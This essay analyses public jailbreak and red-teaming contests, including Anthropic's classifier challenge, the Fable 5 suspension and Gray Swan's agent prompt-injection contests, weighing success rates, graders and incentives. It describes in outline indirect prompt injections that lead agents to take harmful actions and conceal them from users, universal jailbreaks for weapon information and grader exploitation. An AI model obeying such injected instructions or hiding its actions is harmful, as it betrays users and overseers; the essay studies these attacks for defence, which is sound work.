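Anthropic reported that "339 jailbreakers" made more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. A footnote explains that this number includes only people who passed at least one question. The other 13,621 participants passed none. Without the footnote, the chart below that sentence, which shows 339 people passing the first question, could be read as showing that every participant passed it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives 339 as the number of participants and omits the footnote.

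The filter is sensible. The 339 spent about 11 hours each on average, and the others about half an hour, so most participants were probably curious visitors whose failures are weak evidence about a determined attacker. Leaving them out also makes the safeguard look worse per hour, so the filter doesn't favor Anthropic. But it selects people by their results. Someone who worked for 30 hours without passing level one is left out of the 339, though the same person would have counted as "active" in the invited test, so the 183 and the 339 measure different things.

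### One breach in 3,700 hours

It is tempting to conclude that the invited test was too easy on the prototype, or that the newer version was weaker. Neither follows from the counts. If universal jailbreaks turn up independently at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is

e^(−3,000 / 3,700) ≈ 0.44

So if the two systems were equally strong, the first test would still give a clean result about 44% of the time. The figure is 28% with the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, and 13% with the top of the interval, 7,417 hours. If all 10,000 hours of the public challenge count as effort, the rate falls to one per 10,000 hours, and 3,000 hours would give a clean result 74% of the time.

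Zero successes in 3,000 hours of invited testing show with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about one per 1,000 hours. The single success in the public challenge is not much more informative, since it fits any rate from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. If the breach through the faulty software had counted, the invited test would have had one success in roughly 4,720 hours, much like the public challenge.

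The answer depends more on what counts as a success. If the borderline jailbreak also counts, the rate is two per 3,700 hours, and at that rate 3,000 hours would pass without a success about 20% of the time. Counting all four full passes lowers that probability to 4%, which would be reasonable evidence that something had changed between the tests.

The comparison is rough because much had changed. The prototype refused almost half of all requests, and its participants were different people who faced more questions on a wider range of subjects with much less feedback. The figure of 3,700 hours is also uncertain. According to The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave the same figures of about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours on 9 February, when the challenge still had a day to run and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

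The assumption of a steady rate is probably the weakest part. If full passes had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two days, as they did, would have been only about 0.7%. People had to work through the levels first and learned as they went, and the prize was added on day three. The challenge would have had no full passes if it had ended after five days, and probably several more than four if it had run for a month.

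### What counts as breaking it

On launch day, Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still show "concerning gaps".

Anthropic's case for its rule starts with the person it worries about most, someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. This person would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in three would leave them stuck. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate achieved by the most successful participant in the invited test. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

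That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, which the researchers admit is a simplification. It also assumes that attackers can't proceed without an answer from the model, though real attackers might find the easy parts in a library and need the model for only one or two hard ones. In the invited test, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest. Whether nine partly successful reports are reassuring therefore depends on which questions they answered, which a count doesn't show.

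The challenge itself exposed another problem with the rule. Two of the four entrants who passed every level did not have a universal jailbreak even by a generous reading, yet they got detailed answers to all eight questions, as the winners did. They lacked a method that would work on a ninth question with little extra effort. That difference matters to someone with hundreds of questions to ask, but it concerns the attacker's effort, and "no universal jailbreak" could easily lead a reader to think that nobody had obtained the information.

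Willison's objection seems right as a point about reporting. Universal jailbreaks deserve the largest prize because they are the worst kind. A full account would also include how many people passed each level, as Anthropic's chart did, and how much an answer to the hardest question would help someone. Anthropic later partly adopted this approach. In its 2026 tests, it counts any attack that answers more than five of eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability" and reports universal jailbreaks separately.

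### The grader and the missing defenders

Anthropic gave two reasons why its challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone would attack the same target. In normal use, the company could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and patch weaknesses as they appeared.

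Both reasons are good, though the first applies less to an attacker with scientific training, who could judge many answers by reading them. Other features of the challenge favoured Anthropic. It lasted only a week, whereas a serious attacker might have months. Someone who wants the information for its own sake has no reason to report a successful method for $20,000, so the most worrying people may have stayed away or kept their methods secret.

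The grader made mistakes as well. It was a version of Claude, prompted to compare each answer with one from an unguarded model, and it declined to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question 4. Anthropic found that regrading with a fixed grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people who encountered the fault resubmitted. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one level before the end, so these errors are unlikely to have changed the main result.

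A grader can also be too lenient, and Anthropic's figures don't cover that. In the invited test, the best-scoring participants mostly exploited the grading, giving answers that earned points but were not nearly as useful as an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was the weakest part of their system. The public challenge used a similar comparison, so participants may have passed some levels with less dangerous information than the score implied.

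The prototype's worst fault was how often its classifiers blocked harmless questions, such as those from a chemistry student. No grader could have caught this, because participants had no reason to ask about anything except chemical weapons. A system that refused every message would have stopped all 13,960 participants.

### Headlines before and after

Launch coverage relied mainly on the automated test. TechRadar's headline said that Anthropic's system "can stop almost all AI jailbreaks", attributing the claim to the company. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* made a similar claim without attribution. VentureBeat headed its account of the tests "Only 4.4% of jailbreaks successful". That figure is the share of attacks in a fixed set that succeeded. No attacker would keep using most of those attacks after they failed, and the figure doesn't show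 how long a persistent person would need to find one that works.

After the first full pass, The Decoder wrote that someone had got past "all the security mechanisms" within six days. This exaggerated in the other direction, since one entrant had extracted eight answers and almost everyone else had extracted none. The Decoder also reported, correctly at the time, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Four days after Leike's post, Anthropic announced that someone had, so anyone who read only The Decoder's article would have missed the more serious breach.

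The Decoder put its update on the same page as its launch article, so readers could see the two results together. Anthropic also added its updates to its original announcement, and dated each change. That compares well with Golden Gate Claude, whose correction came out months later as a separate technical article. But Anthropic did not change its opening summary, so a hurried reader would still learn there that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, and would have to scroll a long way to find the universal jailbreak.

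By January 2026, Anthropic's summary had become more favorable. In a post about the next version, the company wrote that the first classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, and mentioned the one from the challenge. The technical paper published with that post reports four more, from later tests of the same two-classifier design.

Apart from any effect on its reputation, Anthropic got a lot of testing for its money. It had said from the start that it wanted data to improve the system before deploying it. It paid $55,000, all of it to four entrants, which comes to about $15 for each hour the 339 participants spent, compared with about $20 an hour in the invited test. Anthropic also kept more than 800,000 chats, nearly all of them attempts to break its product by people it did not have to recruit.

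### From the challenge to a product

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, on an updated version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was preparing to meet its own standard for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. On 22 May it moved the participants to a new bounty on the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4, its newest model.

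*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how the original design and three successors fared in human tests. The original was vulnerable because each classifier checked only part of the exchange, and an answer can look harmless without the question. The first successor therefore used an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. This worked better but took 50% more compute, so the researchers first screened exchanges with a filter that needs little compute and sent only suspicious ones on to the exchange classifier.

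In the final version, the cheap filter is a probe, a simple classifier that works on the activations Claude has already computed while writing. It costs almost nothing extra. In a month of live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combined their two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either one alone. This is the kind of practical safety use of a model's activations that Anthropic had only hoped for when it announced Golden Gate Claude, although this system reads the activations without altering them. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation required. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

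| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four people who broke the original design reported working an average of 27 hours each. This is consistent with one breach per 3,700 hours, because that figure also counts the time of everyone who failed. For anyone worried about a single skilled attacker, the 27-hour average is more useful.

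The final version had no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours of attacks, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, that much effort would produce none about 63% of the time. If the rate is calculated per attempt instead of per hour, a system as weak as the original design would have no universal jailbreaks 32% of the time. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is a little more informative. The researchers found one, whereas the original's rate would have produced about four, but a result that low would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

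Together, the three newer designs had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. If the newer designs were no stronger, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 4% of the time. They are therefore probably stronger, although the questions, the payments and the guarded models also changed.

According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such attack on the final version, but its bounty record can't rule one out, because a similar record had already proved misleading for its predecessor.

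### When a narrow jailbreak took a model offline

The old argument about partial jailbreaks had practical consequences in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon reported bypassing the safeguards and getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

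In its defence, Anthropic called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in a statement that Willison quotes. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request, thought there had been no jailbreak. In her view, the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and received it.

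On this evidence the government overreacted. The strongest reason for thinking so is that the attack gave people nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. The jailbreak was also non-universal, but that is a weaker reason, because a narrow jailbreak could be catastrophic if the one thing it unlocked were bad enough. Anthropic has started drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores how far an attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

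A shared scale won't end every dispute, because people also disagree about the facts. In the same month, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest was general public information.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but, as Anthropic admitted, interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of further cyber jailbreaks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much legitimate work, but still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology.

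## Open red-teaming competitions and what their attack data are worth

Anthropic's February 2025 challenge tested one company's safeguard. On 8 March 2025, the security company Gray Swan opened a month-long contest in which anyone could attack 22 models from eight companies for cash prizes. A contest like this can compare models under the same rules, and it gives laboratories a large collection of attacks to study. But a few dozen skilled people may supply most of those attacks, which makes the published success rates easy to misread.

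### Earlier contests and a password game

Gandalf, a browser game from the security company Lakera, went online in May 2023. Players try to get a password out of a model, and each level is harder than the last. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports more than a million players, over 40 million prompts and password guesses, and more than 25 years of combined playing time. That is about 13 minutes per player, so the data probably contain far more casual attempts than serious attacks. Researchers value the data mainly because they show how players change their approach when a defence stops them, which a fixed list of attacks cannot show.

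In the HackAPrompt competition of 2023, 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts for ten challenges, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). An entrant won a challenge by making the model output a set phrase or a hidden key. A simple program can check this without mistakes, but printing a set phrase harms no one, so the successes show only that a prompt can make the model fail to follow its instructions.

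The exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023 was broader and shallower. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' totals of 2,244 people, eight models, and over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in two and a half days. Contestants had 50 minutes each and could win a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers wanted a wide range of people, including 120 community college students, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. That makes sense for a topic such as misinformation, where a security specialist may not know what to look for. Contestants averaged fewer than eight conversations each, too few for a sustained attack. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner explains that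 contestants the following year were asked to find major flaws instead of one-off breaks.

OpenAI also asked for flaws instead of a count. When it released two open models on 5 August 2025, it offered $500,000 to people who found problems in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*). More than 5,900 people entered, in over 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, notes that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities and presents it as a case of evaluation running alongside a rapid release. Because anyone could already have downloaded the model, the findings might improve OpenAI's next one but could not fix the copies in circulation.

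### A month of attacks on 22 models

The targets in Gray Swan's contest were agents, models that can act through tools such as a database or an ordering system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 44 scenarios. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant has to obtain someone else's record. Entrants wrote to some agents directly and attacked others through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or a log file.

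Entrants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled quickly on each submission, and entrants could appeal its rulings to AISI's staff. Gray Swan (2025) also gave prizes for reporting harmless requests that a model had refused, whereas Anthropic's contest had given people no reason to look for such false alarms.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a smaller contest, limited to indirect attacks, that Gray Swan held in late 2025. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10.

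| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Range between models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Further rounds followed in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet in October, with $300,000 in prizes sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

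Gray Swan has published much less data than it has collected. After the spring contest, it gave the co-sponsoring laboratories every attack, and its researchers built a benchmark from 4,700 of the best, with a private leaderboard so that developers could not simply train against it. After the late-2025 contest, it released the testing software and 95 attacks on one open model, Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model. Each laboratory got the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got everything. Some secrecy is right, because publishing thousands of working attacks would be reckless, but outsiders cannot check how a different way of counting would change the success rates.

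### One contest, three success rates

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou presented Gray Swan's results both as a 100% attack success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats. Both figures are fair, but they measure different things. The 100% means that entrants broke every model on every target behaviour at least once, with an average of nearly 1,900 attempts for each pairing of a model and a scenario. Anyone who takes it to mean that every attack works overestimates the success rate by a factor of almost 30.

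The spring paper also gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. This can't have the same denominator as the 3.5%. One rate may be per submission and the other per attempt. In the later contest, entrants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Someone who tries ten versions and submits the best will have a much higher success rate per submission than per attempt.

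The rules can also lower the rate. In another of its contests, Gray Swan required each entry to work in several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. Bandana Kaur (2026) argues more generally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how people attack, what counts as success, what the attacker can see and do, and which attempts get sampled.

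### Comparing models under the same attacks

These rates are best used to compare models within one contest, because every model faces the same rules. In spring 2025, attacks succeeded in 6.49% of chats with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.47% of chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. Each model faced more than 75,000 chats, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck. Smaller gaps are less reliable. OpenAI's o3, for example, joined near the end, after entrants had practised on other models for weeks, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated its rate of 2.5%.

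Kaur's analysis explains why the rates are more useful here than the bare fact that somebody broke a model. Suppose a contest would break a fraction q₁ of unsafe models and q₀ of safe ones. Surviving the contest multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, survival cuts those odds to a ninth of their previous value. If q₀ is 0.85, it cuts them only to two-thirds. Being broken multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀, which is close to 1 when a contest breaks nearly every model. A month of attacks that defeats all 22 models is therefore a poor way to tell them apart unless someone also records how hard each was to break.

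Comparing one contest with another is much riskier. The drop in attack success rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.47% in the spring to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% later in the year may not reflect progress, because the later contest had different scenarios, different participants and a rule about concealment. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say two attack success rates are comparable only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. They liken the usual mistake to comparing one treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate.

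Replaying the same attacks against every model removes some of these differences. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest against all 13 contest models and two others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the contest, failed on 45% of the attacks, while Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier failed on 53% and 51%. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed on 16%.

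That last comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, since 344 of the attacks were in the collection because they had already worked on it. But the newer model still resisted the attacks better when those 344 are left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on the rest would be about 37% even if all 344 had worked on it again, while Gemini 3 Pro's would be no more than about 18%. The contest doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would fare against people free to adapt to it, because nobody in the contest had attacked it.

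### Counting attempts or counting people

In the late-2025 contest, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of all activity. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word still counted as new.

A hypothetical contest shows how this can distort a ranking. A hundred people attack two models, A and B. Ninety-eight are newcomers who make ten attempts on each model, and two are experts. The experts happen to find a reusable method for attacking A early on, and because the prizes reward the number of successes, they spend nearly all their time on A.

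| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' attempts | 980 | 980 |
| Newcomers' successes (one each) | 20 | 40 |
| Experts' attempts | 1,000 | 20 |
| Experts' successes | 200 | 2 (one each) |
| Successes per attempt | 220 of 1,980 (11.1%) | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) |
| People who succeeded | 22 of 100 (22%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

In the same results, model A looks more than twice as weak as model B when counted per attempt, but model B looks almost twice as weak as model A when counted per person. The reversal comes entirely from where two people chose to spend their time.

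The per-person figure is better for judging how easily a newcomer can break each model, but it treats a person who tried ten times like one who tried 500. It also obscures the experts' results, which were a 20% success rate per attempt on model A and 10% on model B. The model B rate comes from only 20 attempts, so it gives almost no idea of what the experts could have done in a week. A fairer design would give each person the same number of attempts on each model, in random order, and report how many people had succeeded after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

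Gray Swan took some precautions against this problem. In the late-2025 contest, it gave the models different false names for each entrant, so that nobody could steer the crowd towards a particular model, and which model appeared first was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. This makes it less likely that the broad ranking is an accident. But the best attackers could still have put much more effort into some models than others, and models close together in the ranking could well change places if the count were per person.

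Concentration also makes the results look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate against tool-using agents, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Treating roughly 90,000 attempts as independent would give an interval about that narrow. When a few dozen people make most of the attempts and reuse whatever works, the true uncertainty must be considerably larger. Resampling people instead of individual attempts would show how much larger.

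### Ordinary use and determined experts

Neither way of counting measures the risk in ordinary use. Most emails an agent reads contain no attack, and most attackers know far less than these entrants did. In the late-2025 contest, entrants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround some of the models, so the rates describe the models alone instead of the products people use.

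Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack. The conditions did favour the attacker, but the term could mislead anyone worried about a determined expert. The rates average over everyone who took part, including people still learning, so an expert's success rate could be several times higher. As in Anthropic's challenge, the most dangerous experts may also have stayed away.

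The prizes also affect which attacks people try. In the spring contest, the main leaderboard counted unique breaks, meaning distinct pairs of model and behaviour. The top five entrants all finished on 924, which is 21 times 44, so they had probably broken every pair available to them and were competing on speed. An entrant who has broken a pair has little reason to look for a better way to do it.

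A small experiment from June 2026 shows how much the conditions matter. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. At the 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest, about 30 would have succeeded. The newer model may be stronger, and Irarrázaval had given it explicit rules against obeying emails. People also averaged only three attempts each. It would be a mistake to conclude from this result that email agents are safe, or from Gray Swan's 100% that they are hopeless.

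### Training on the attacks

Attack data are also useful for training a model to resist attacks, though a bigger collection isn't necessarily better. Meta had already found this with public feedback on BlenderBot 3. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports a direct test with two automated attack tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. Researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods that neither had been trained on.

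At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11. Forty tasks is a small test, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think this is probably because a tool that finds one working trick tends to reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist that trick and little else.

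Human entrants probably produce more varied attacks than those tools, but prizes for the number of successes also encourage people to repeat similar attacks. One person submitted 63 near-identical ones, and a laboratory that trained on all 8,648 successes without sorting them could easily overestimate how much it had learned. The most valuable attacks may be the rarest. The replay included only 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Those 44 are probably more useful for training or testing a strong model than several hundred of the others.

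A contest designed to produce better training data could pay more for a new attack method than for another success with an old one. OpenAI did this by rewarding novelty, which required human judges to decide what was new.

### Who gains from a contest

Gray Swan sells security services to several of the companies whose models it ranks. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, presented the second contest with the headline "no model came out clean", which is accurate and also good for Gray Swan's business. The company promised entrants on its *Agent Red Teaming* page that it would not train its own defences on their attacks, but it has still gained a community of about 15,000 people and a way to spot talent. It also runs private contests for laboratories, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

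The laboratories get attack data and, if their models do well, a ranking that reflects well on them. Readers of the ranking should know that Anthropic proposed the late-2025 contest and commented on its design and on the paper, whose authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An Anthropic model then came first, as one had in the spring. This does not show that anybody biased the contest. The models were anonymous and a program checked the agent's actions, which would have made that difficult, and Anthropic's models also did well when Gray Swan replayed the attacks.

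Companies also had some control over whether poor results appeared under their names. When Gray Swan published its spring ranking, seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at the laboratories' request, and none of the seven was in the top eight. If anonymity were unrelated to performance, the chance of this would be about 2%. That calculation treats the seven as separate decisions, but one company may have requested anonymity for several models. Some models were also still unreleased, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy. Even so, requiring sponsors to agree to be named before they see the results would remove the suspicion that they were hiding poor performance.

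Entrants' rewards vary widely. In the spring contest, 161 people won money, so more than nine in ten got none. The top ten shared about $53,700, nearly a third of the total, and got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. Gray Swan paid roughly $2.80 for each successful attack, which is very little for skilled work. Its recruitment post, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, also offered a draw for five laptops, with better odds for people who invited friends. This is a good way to attract many entrants, but they are unlikely to be a representative group.

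Some entrants are mainly after a credential. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance tools, promoted its own platform when it announced its top-ten place in OpenAI's contest (Newswire, *Holistic AI Named Top 10 Winner in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Red Teaming Hackathon*). Others come to learn. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) quotes a prize winner who said he had learned a lot from reading about the model's defences against prompt injection and analysing the results of the attacks. That is a benefit of these contests, and playing Gandalf for 13 minutes may well teach someone more about the weakness of chatbots than reading a warning does.

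### Faults that internal teams miss

Organisers answer most of these criticisms by pointing to what contests find. Gray Swan says that large public contests provide information that internal testing often misses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that evaluators need people who keep inventing attacks, because models become robust to the known ones.

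This reply is convincing when the aim is to find faults. Most of the 22 models came from large companies that test their products, yet within a month strangers had broken every model on every target behaviour. The companies may have known about some of those weaknesses and released the models anyway, but it is hard to believe that they had anticipated all 62,000 successes. Gray Swan's best entrant on its original site was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company looking for security engineers probably wouldn't have hired.

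Evidence that the contests led to fixes is mostly indirect. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that laboratories have made their models substantially more robust since the company opened its first contest in September 2024, when clever entrants could usually break even the best-guarded models within about a day. He has an interest in saying so, but Gemini 3 Pro's results in the replay are consistent with his claim. Neither shows that contest data caused the improvement, because the laboratories were also doing a great deal of their own work. For example, OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models and used it to make them more robust because, according to its *GPT-Red* (2026), existing red teaming could not keep up.

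Fredrikson also says that fewer people now have both the skill and the motivation to attack the strongest agents. This makes falling success rates harder to interpret, because a model can look safer only because the best attackers have lost interest. Gray Swan could check for this by including the same unchanged older model in every round. If entrants kept breaking it as often as before but broke its successor less often, the decline would reflect a difference between the models rather than a change in the attackers.
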